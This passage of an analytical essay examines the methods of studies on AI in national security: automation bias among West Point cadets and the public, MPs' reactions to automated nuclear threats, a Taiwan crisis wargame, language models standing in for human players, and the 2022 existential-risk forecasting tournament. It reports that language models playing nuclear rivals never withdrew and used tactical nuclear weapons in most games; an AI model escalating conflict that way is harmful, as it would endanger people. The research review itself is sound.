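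Horowitz and Kahn's original data support this reading. Across the nine countries, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after advice from an AI, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. People with the best practice scores followed a well-tested AI about 20 per cent of the time and one still in testing about 16 per cent, while those with low scores treated the two much the same. Kahn and colleagues found the same contrast between the cadets and the public, but here it appears among ordinary adults.

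The researchers respond mainly with a regression that adjusts for practice scores. After this adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 per cent lower than the public's, and practice scores did not predict this error. This response is reasonable but has two weaknesses.

Five practice rounds are too few to measure skill well. A person who guesses every time has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four right. Judging by the spread of the 9,000 adults' scores, only about a fifth of the variation reflected differences in skill, and the rest was luck. Adjusting for a score like this therefore removes only a small part of the influence of skill.

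The measure of automation bias also does not separate skill from deference to the AI, because only people whose first answer was right can switch from a right answer to wrong advice. Suppose one participant's first answer is right 50 per cent of the time, and the participant abandons 36 per cent of those right answers when the advice is wrong. Another's first answer is right 90 per cent of the time, and that participant abandons 20 per cent of them. Both switch to wrong advice in 18 per cent of the rounds where the advice is wrong, so the regression would treat them as equally biased.

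The nine-country data also allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap skill could explain. Each extra correct practice round was associated with a switching rate about 0.8 points lower. The cadets averaged 1.25 more correct rounds than the public, which accounts for about 1 point of the 9-point gap between 23 and 14 per cent. But if four fifths of the variation in scores is luck, the true effect of skill would be about five times as large, and skill would account for about 5 of the 9 points. Given the uncertainty in the original estimate, the figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 points.

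West Point may still make a difference, because skill may itself come partly from military education. But if the cadets resisted wrong advice because they were good at recognising aircraft, an army or a government agency should train people in the job they are doing, and a general course about AI might help much less. Officials who use an AI system to summarise a laboratory's safety tests would then need to know enough to check the summary themselves.

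The regression also gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protects people. The cadets scored much higher than the public on an index of AI knowledge, experience and familiarity (0.41 against 0.25), but in the combined sample, people with higher scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice. However, a straight-line regression could miss a curved relationship like the one Horowitz and Kahn had found, in which people with a little background in AI relied on it most and those with a lot relied on it less.

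### Three years and nine countries

Chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use between the survey of the public and the survey of the cadets. Kahn and colleagues give three reasons why this should not matter. First, recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. Second, it is unclear whether the average person's understanding of AI has changed much, especially outside the United States. Third, the most important difference between the samples is the cadets' training, which does not depend on when the public was surveyed.

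The pictures were the same, which supports the argument about the task, but the experiment measured how people respond to an adviser labelled as AI, and three years of using chatbots could well change that. The argument about public understanding is a guess, and the researchers say that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 undoubtedly accounts for some of the cadets' higher scores. Under Horowitz and Kahn's theory, young people whose background in AI had grown since 2022 might rely on it less by 2025, which would narrow the gap. The argument about training assumes what the comparison is supposed to test.

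The cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for country in their analysis, but the regression that compares cadets with the public does not. If each country contributed equally, about 78 of the 702 members of the public would have been American. Together they would have faced wrong AI advice in about 87 of the easier rounds, too few for a precise comparison with the cadets.

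The two groups may also have differed in effort. A course director had invited the cadets, whereas members of the public were answering a polling company's survey. On average, the public sample scored about 50 per cent in practice, ignored the description of the adviser, and followed some wrong advice, as would someone who clicked through without checking the guide.

A better test of training would compare cadets at the start and end of their studies, or randomly assign half of them to take the AI course before the experiment. Surveying a sample of American students in the same month would control for both date and country. Horowitz, who used to work at the Pentagon, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

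### What the original study assumed about the public

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults to learn about national security decisions, and they gave several reasons for studying the public. Citing Kertzer's work, they argued that the public is often a good proxy for elites when there is no theoretical reason to expect different preferences, and that nobody in government yet has decades of experience with AI. They also saw no reason to think the public would differ on the aircraft identification task from the people who do it for real, who are relatively junior personnel rather than White House officials. Finally, elite samples from nine countries would be hard to recruit and combine.

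The point about junior personnel is a good one because it matches the stand-ins to the people who do this job, though a study about generals would need a different argument. Horowitz and Kahn had suggested studying people directly involved in military work as a next step, and their own follow-up contradicted the assumption that the public would perform like junior personnel. The cadets did much better in practice, changed their answers less, and paid attention to how well tested the adviser was.

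The 9,000 adults averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, so most of them could barely do the task. The original results are therefore limited evidence about professionals, even though the sample was large and representative in seven of the nine countries. They are good evidence of how people use advice when they cannot judge the answer themselves.

### From cadets to officers

The cadets are also students, standing in for the officers they will become. Kahn and colleagues defend the choice by saying that many senior army leaders come from West Point, that cadets receive training in AI, and that all of them go through basic military training. This is convincing for a task that junior officers might do within a year or two, but less so for decisions by commanders with 20 years of service. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with officers in mid-career and later.

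*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 study of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare senior officers for higher command. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the army used a new AI technology in a large war, and rated how much they would trust the technology. The scenarios varied at random in nine features, such as the technology's accuracy and the number of civilians it killed.

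On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 when humans shared control with the system and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether an adversary such as China had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

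Lushenko then repeated the experiment with student officers. He writes in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers to the survey, and that nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at ordinary universities, completed it in November 2023. The cadets trusted AI more than the officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

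The two comparisons suggest that sensitivity to a system's reliability grows with professional experience, with the public reacting least and senior officers most. If so, even studies of cadets would understate how much evidence of reliability matters to commanders. This inference is tentative because one study measured changes in participants' answers while the other measured their stated trust, and the cadets came from different programmes. Both of Lushenko's samples were also convenience samples.

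People's stated trust in AI may also be a poor guide to how they use its advice. In Kahn and colleagues' data, the cadets and the public had almost the same average trust score (0.61 and 0.59) but behaved very differently, and a person's score did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Lushenko's results therefore show which systems officers say they would trust, but not whether officers would catch a trusted system's mistakes.

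In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko says to the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they don't trust. Sparrow warns senior commanders against assuming that younger people will feel and behave as they do. The same caution applies to researchers who use 22-year-olds to predict what colonels will do.

### Military samples that ignored or distrusted the AI

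In other experiments, military participants treated AI advice differently. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 Australian officer cadets watch 12 short films each and decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some films carried labels like those produced by AI object-recognition software, some of which were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference. The cadets could see the person for themselves and seem to have relied on that rather than on the labels. But if the films were spread evenly across the types of label, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so it does not rule out smaller effects.

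A much larger study found that serving personnel distrusted the AI. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a real target-recommendation system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no sign of automation bias.

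At West Point, by contrast, it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The studies differ in country, task and stakes as well as in experience, so their results cannot show which of these explains the difference. Misidentifying an aircraft in a picture harms nobody, even within the scenario. The studies also define "algorithm aversion" differently. In the Israeli experiment it means trusting an AI less than a human who supplies similar information, and in the American one it means not changing an answer after correct advice. The 44 per cent figure for the cadets therefore does not show whether they were more or less averse than the Israeli personnel.

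An experiment that uses a realistic replica and serving personnel may still not reproduce behavior in a war. Schneier (2026) reprinted the study's abstract in a blog post, *AI for Military Support*, and a reader there wondered whether people act differently when researchers are watching. The reader pointed to the study's passage on reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, approved some of its suggested targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. If the reports were right, the personnel who hesitated in the experiment were a poor guide to how their colleagues behave on duty.

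## Members of Parliament and security professionals in AI crisis scenarios

Members of Parliament and national security specialists are closer to decisions about military AI than cadets are, and two research teams have studied how they respond to fictional crises that involve it. In one study, British MPs individually answered a survey similar to one that members of the public had already taken. In the other, specialists argued in teams as they played a crisis game, and language models then simulated teams playing it.

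### Nuclear threats carried out by a computer

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked whether a nuclear threat works better when a machine would carry it out. Their reasoning comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Similarly, a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer cannot back down at the last moment, and enemies may take the threat more seriously.

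Participants read a scenario in which Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Putin publicly warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO does so. In the third, an AI system would launch the weapon automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft, and said whether Britain should use them anyway. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO obeyed the warning.

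The researchers ran the experiment three times.

- In September 2023, 800 British people on Prolific read the vague warning and then one of the two nuclear threats, chosen at random.
- In February 2024, about 1,060 more did the same with softer wording. The researchers removed a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision.
- In October 2024, 117 MPs took part through the polling company YouGov. They read the softer wording and saw all three versions, with the two nuclear threats in random order.

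Schwartz and Horowitz cite Kertzer's meta-analysis as a reason to expect MPs to react like the public, but they tested MPs anyway because other studies had found large gaps between elites and the public on nuclear weapons. The 117 MPs they tested were about 18 per cent of the House of Commons. Labour members made up 67 per cent of the sample, compared with 61 per cent of the House.

Explicit nuclear threats affected every group. In the first public sample, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose much less, from 34 to about 39 per cent. But their support for crossing the line fell by 13 percentage points when the threat was automated, so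 they were at least as willing as the public to change their policy.

The table compares the automated threat with the one that Putin would carry out himself.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, first sample | Public, second sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | +12.3 points | Higher, significant | +0.6 points, not significant |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher, significant | Higher, not significant | +0.18 on a 7-point scale, significant |
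| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | +13 points | Higher, significant | +1.6 points, not significant |

The MPs reacted to automation only in the middle row. They were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer would respond, although they thought the computer hardly more likely to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or that they would find it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. They tested neither idea. The result is also one of three outcomes, with a p-value of about 0.04 on the full scale.

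### Why the MPs did not expect more accidents

The bottom row matters most for AI policy. People who think automation makes accidental nuclear war more likely have a strong reason to support banning automation. A researcher who had surveyed only the public would have wrongly concluded that MPs share this worry.

The small number of MPs probably does not explain the result, because each MP judged both threats, which makes the comparison much more precise than 117 people would normally allow. Judging by the significance levels of the MPs' other percentage estimates, the standard error was probably about 2 points. The 95 per cent interval would then run from about -2 to +5.5 points, well below 13.

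However, 13 points is the wrong benchmark because it comes from the sample that read the stronger wording, and being told that a computer has the final say probably makes people more afraid of a malfunction. The second public sample read the same wording as the MPs. The effect there was significant, so with about 530 people in each group it was probably at least 3 or 4 points. If it was 5 points, the MPs' result is compatible with it and there may be no gap between MPs and the public, but chance is a poor explanation for the difference if it was 10.

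The change of design could have made the effect look larger or smaller, because people who see two threats in a row may exaggerate the difference or repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research by Clifford and colleagues, who found that repeated questions give similar effects to the usual design, with smaller standard errors. The MPs also changed their answers about crossing the line, so they were not simply repeating themselves.

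A researcher could remove the problem by using only the first nuclear threat that each MP read, since the order was random. But this would leave two groups of about 58, and if answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would rise to about 5.5. The study would then miss even a true effect of 13 points about a third of the time. A better option would be to give the MPs' version of the survey to another thousand people on Prolific. If they also saw little difference in accident risk, the design would be responsible for the MPs' result.

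The remaining possibility is that MPs really do think differently. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that policymakers have more faith in the tests a country would run before switching on such a system, which is plausible, but they did not ask the MPs about testing. In the public samples, hawkishness, views on NATO and self-assessed knowledge of AI and international relations did not change the effects in any consistent way. If MPs differ from the public, the reason is probably something that hardly varies among people on Prolific, such as experience of government.

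The most likely explanation seems to be that the size of the effect really differs between the two groups, because the MPs' estimates also moved less when the threat became explicit, and both groups made that comparison in much the same way. The evidence does not rule out that MPs see some extra danger of accidents in automation.

### Specialists in a Taiwan crisis

For *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academic research played a crisis game in 48 teams. They took the roles of senior American officials advising the president, such as the deputy secretary of defense. In the game, Chinese militia boats are harassing an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan, and the navy has a new AI system that can choose targets and fire at them.

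In the first move, the teams recommended rules for opening fire, which could let the AI fire by itself, let it choose targets while a human fired, or keep both decisions with humans. The researchers randomly varied whether the system had judged threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time in testing or 95 to 99 per cent, and whether its crew had basic or thorough training. In the second move, the president had used the weapon whatever the team advised, and it had killed Chinese fishermen. The teams then chose how to respond to a China that was either trying to calm the situation or preparing to take control of the seas around Taiwan.

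China's behavior affected what the teams did, but the AI weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. This is surprising, because a system that is wrong up to 30 per cent of the time is far more dangerous than one that is wrong at most 5 per cent, and the cadets at West Point had relied more on an adviser described as well tested.

But 48 teams is a very small sample. If half of them received each description, and about half would normally choose a given action, the standard error of the effect is about 14 percentage points. The game had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least about 40 points. If high accuracy had raised the share of teams letting the AI choose targets from 40 to 60 per cent, the researchers would probably have missed it. A team that insists on a human firing decision also has less reason to care how accurate the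 machine is. The result therefore does not show that security professionals ignore the reliability of AI weapons.

### What a team adds

Like the politicians in the paired experiments, the MPs answered alone, without colleagues who knew different things or challenged their opinions.

Deliberation may still change less than expected. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested three biases that can make conflict more likely: taking more risks when a choice is worded as a loss, reading hostile intent into harmful events, and thinking less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary. Of nearly 4,000 participants, 760 decided alone and the rest talked in online chatrooms, in 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with a leader. Both kinds of group were about as biased as individuals. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette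 (2022), in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, that the work challenges the idea that groups are a panacea.

For those three biases, lone respondents are reasonable stand-ins for groups. This is less clear for real advisers, who know one another and have careers to protect. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, argues that decisions about war depend on how foreign policy experience is divided between leaders and their advisers. A chatroom of strangers can have a leader, but it cannot reproduce a president with no foreign policy experience whose advisers have spent decades in the field.

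Using teams also reduces statistical power, because each team produces a single decision. If the 214 specialists had answered alone, the smallest effect of accuracy that the study could reliably detect would have dropped from about 40 points to 19.

Wargames let researchers observe how players reach a decision. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that much of a wargame's value lies in the reasoning and social dynamics, which players can explain in the discussion afterwards. A survey might show that officials approved an AI weapon, while listening to a team could show that one member asked how the navy had tested it and the others changed the subject.

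### Language models in place of the players

Lamparth and colleagues deliberately used language models, which are usually a problem in online samples, to simulate players. They gave three OpenAI models the game's instructions and the backgrounds of invented players, and had each model write a six-person team's discussion and then state the team's decisions. Each model played 80 games. If this worked, researchers could replace hard-to-recruit professionals with software.

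GPT-4 and GPT-4o resembled the human teams in which factors mattered: China's behavior did, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. The models matched the humans less well on individual actions. Out of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the humans did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. These matches are loose, because "about as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, an action that half of the human teams chose would count as a match unless the model's rate was about 18 percentage points higher or lower.

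All three models were more likely than the humans to order the fleet to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets while a human fired. In the second move, all three were more likely to increase domestic weapons production.

The simulated discussions were poor imitations of human ones. The players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the decisions. A researcher therefore could not use these models to learn how teams of generals and diplomats differ, let alone how experts differ from students.

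Researchers have since tested newer models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of students on four simulated crises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of decisions in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would match the students' 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and agreement in the second round was no better than chance.

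The researchers conclude that models diverge from humans as a crisis develops. A simpler explanation may be that their prompt asks the model for both rounds in a single answer, whereas the students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again. Only one group of students played each actor in a crisis, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first. The paper refers to "expert judgment", but the humans were MBA students, so the study compares two kinds of stand-in for experts.

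Two other tests of models had no human players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and Panda and Reddie report that one side or the other used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that their models avoided war in a border crisis until one side was given the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran the game only a few times and say they cannot tell which of its features made the difference.

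Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide data on models, not people. The strongest argument against this is that a model does not need to think like a person to predict how people will react to a treatment. This is also the usual argument for convenience samples.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, tested that argument by rerunning the three group experiments on hawkish biases with GPT-4o in place of each participant. The effects in the simulated and human groups had the same direction in five of six comparisons. That is promising, but random guessing would do at least as well about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o reproduced the wording effect in every setting, but that effect is among the best-known findings in psychology, so the model may have been repeating its training data. Similarly, when League and Dawson's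 models played the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

The model did not predict who would react more strongly. Zhu and colleagues made 108 comparisons of how an effect varied with people's characteristics. The human and simulated results agreed in 91 of them, but in all 91 neither showed a significant difference. The simulation reproduced none of the significant differences found in humans. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to simulate experts, and Kertzer's meta-analysis had the same problem with null results.

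Zhu and colleagues also checked whether simulated answers can improve an estimate from a small human sample. The method starts with the model's estimate for a large group and corrects it by the model's error among the people tested. Suppose the model predicts an effect of 20 points for the whole group. Among the people tested, it predicts 15 points, but the real effect is 8. The corrected estimate is then 20 + (8 - 15) = 13 points.

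With a quarter of the human data, the best version of this method had an average error of 0.085, compared with 0.086 for the human data alone. When the researchers deliberately made the human sample unrepresentative, adding the model's answers reduced the error in 41 per cent of trials but increased it on average. The correction also needs some people from the target population. Researchers cannot recruit leaders of AI laboratories, and correcting the model with students would adjust it toward the students' answers.

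A more modest use of a model is to have it play the other side. *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes how, in November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had NATO defence attachés respond to an AI-run adversary in an Arctic crisis. The institute was testing the AI, not the attachés, but researchers could use the same arrangement to study professionals without recruiting a second team of them.

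### Professionals in a fictional crisis

Like other elite samples, these participants are largely stand-ins themselves. Most MPs are not ministers and would have no direct say in a nuclear crisis. Those in the Taiwan game had relevant careers, but they were playing deputy cabinet officials, and people who have briefed such officials may not behave as the officials would.

The task also remains artificial. In the Taiwan game, the president used the AI weapon even if the team had advised against it. This gave every team the same second move and made the results easy to compare, but a cautious team could not prevent the accident. League and Dawson add that games strongly bias players towards action, and that this bias does not exist in reality.

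The survey also lacked the stakes of a real crisis. Weeks after the MPs took it, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Russia's nuclear rhetoric would not deter Britain from supporting Ukraine. Schwartz and Horowitz think their results cast doubt on this, since explicit threats made MPs more willing to back down. But Starmer was speaking partly to Moscow, while the MPs were answering a pollster. In a real crisis, MPs would have to vote while their party, the press and Britain's allies watched, and either the fear of war or the fear of seeming weak could prove stronger.

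Lamparth and colleagues also had no comparison group of students or members of the public, so their game cannot show whether recruiting 214 specialists changed the answers. Because the briefing and decision forms already exist, running the same game with a few dozen teams of students would take a fraction of the effort of assembling the professionals.

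## Experts, superforecasters and the public in the 2022 existential risk tournament

Nobody can say whether the MPs and the specialists judged their crises well, because the crises never happened. Forecasts about the real world are easier to check, since researchers can score them once the outcomes are known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for 89 generalists with a record of accurate forecasting and 80 specialists. It also asked members of the public some of the questions. By mid-2025 it knew the outcomes of 38 questions and could compare the groups' accuracy.

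### Tetlock's experts and the first superforecasters

The institute's president, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, began studying experts in the 1980s. According to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant. He collected and scored predictions by such experts, and reported their poor record in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) summarizes research on geopolitics as showing that experts often perform at chance levels when forecasting specific political events, meaning that they do no better than someone who gives every possible outcome the same probability.

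In 2011 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year forecasting contest organized by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), their team of online volunteers won easily. Tetlock and Mellers had grouped the most accurate 2 per cent of the volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, into teams. The volunteers reportedly beat the intelligence services' own analysts too, though much of the evidence remains secret, and some analysts may have been answering questions outside their specialties.

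Superforecasters are an unusual stand-in sample because researchers choose them for past accuracy rather than convenience. But they earned that record on short-range questions with clear answers. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that such questions leave out the messiness of real problems.

### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The experts typically worked on the risks in question at universities, research laboratories or think tanks, and about 30 of them were AI specialists. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again.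 Each team wrote a shared page with the best argument for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower ones, and the points on which members still disagreed.

Organizers can pay participants for accuracy on a question about 2024, but the answer to a question about 2100 will come too late for that. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had named this slow feedback as one reason ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly. For questions about years after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict the other participants' forecasts and earn more the closer they come. Suppose one participant predicts that the median forecast for some risk will be 5 per cent among superforecasters and 6 per cent among experts, while another predicts 2 and 11. If the medians turn out to be 2 and 12, the second participant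 scores higher, whatever either of them thinks about the risk itself. The organizers also offered prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

### How far apart the groups were on AI

In a post written with the institute, Hadshar gives the median estimates for AI. A catastrophe means that more than 10 per cent of humans die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

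| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of AI risk by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gives a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and the median superforecaster 9 per cent. The groups also differed on other risks, and the gap in percentage points was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war.

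Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite the prizes. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when a question was too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

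In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The superforecasters' median grew by a larger factor (4.4 against 3), but the experts' rose by about five times as many percentage points. A researcher who wants to say that two groups respond alike to a scenario has to choose the scale first, and with probabilities this small the choice can reverse the answer.

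The same survey shows that the groups disagree about more than how fast AI will advance. Even assuming general AI arrives, the experts' estimate of extinction risk was six times the superforecasters'. These ratios are rough, because only 78 superforecasters and 23 experts answered and the extinction question was worded slightly differently from the tournament's.

The experts may also have been more worried than their colleagues. According to figures quoted by readers who commented on the institute's announcement, about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters. Those who stayed were willing to debate existential risk for months. They are a convenience sample of experts, so the table above cannot show what AI specialists in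 general believe.

### The public survey

The survey of the public ran alongside the tournament. In another post with the institute, Williams describes the respondents as college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. They answered a subset of the tournament's questions without giving reasons. They were much gloomier about the future of humanity than either the experts or the superforecasters.

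| Group | Median year of human extinction | Median number of people still to be born |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 15,000 | 500 billion |
| Experts | 6261 | 135 billion |
| Public | 2500 | 9 billion |

The public's two answers are inconsistent. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, about 62 billion people would be born by 2500. Respondents may simply have imagined a disaster and named a year.

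According to comments on the announcement, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage. One commenter suspected that examples of very rare events lowered the answers more than the odds format itself. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities. This is Druckman and Kam's point about settled opinions, and it is plausible. But without the same comparison among experts, nobody knows how much of the 3 per cent in the first table comes from the percentage format.

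### The score on 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes. These questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a significant difference.

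The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. If accuracy scores follow a bell curve, a typical respondent would be at about the 3rd percentile, ahead of only about 6 of the 169 participants. The comparison can cover only those of the 38 questions that were on the public survey. It also changes the people, the task and the setting at once, since participants had months to think, teammates to argue with and money at stake, while the public filled in a questionnaire.

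Lack of specialist knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason for the public's low score, because most superforecasters also lacked it and they matched the experts. Differences in skill with probabilities, effort and time are more likely explanations. Crowdworkers in an AI risk study could therefore forecast much worse than experts, even on questions where knowledge of AI hardly helps.

Neither group predicted AI progress well. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

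| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters on all four outcomes. Each outcome was between two and four times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. The four outcomes are far from independent, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would have missed all of them, so together they may provide little more evidence than one outcome. The combined ratio would be about 65 if they were independent.

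The experts' forecasts for climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore come from general optimism about technology in their own field.

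Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

The experts seem to have remained better at forecasting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared later forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and that AI experts underestimated it less.

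### Why accuracy does not settle the long-run question

The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run estimates were all close to zero, and none was significant. Accuracy on these questions therefore gives researchers little basis for deciding whose estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe to trust.

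With about 169 participants, the standard error of a correlation is roughly 0.08, so the tournament could have missed a weak link between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates. A score based on 38 questions also depends a good deal on luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

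A stronger correlation would be of limited help because the resolved AI questions measured how fast systems improve. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on whether advanced systems would try to harm people, whether they could, and whether humans would give them control of anything important. Someone can be good at predicting test scores without having special insight into these other factors. A commenter on the announcement quotes the full report as finding surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. If both groups predict much the same events for the next few years, those events cannot show which group is right.

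Humanity's survival until 2100 would be weak evidence for the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk over the experts', favoring it by a factor of only 1.03.

Some medium-term questions will be more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If he does, that will favor the experts by nine to one on the arrival of general AI. It will be much weaker evidence about extinction, since the groups' estimates of that risk still differed by a factor of six when they assumed that such systems would arrive.

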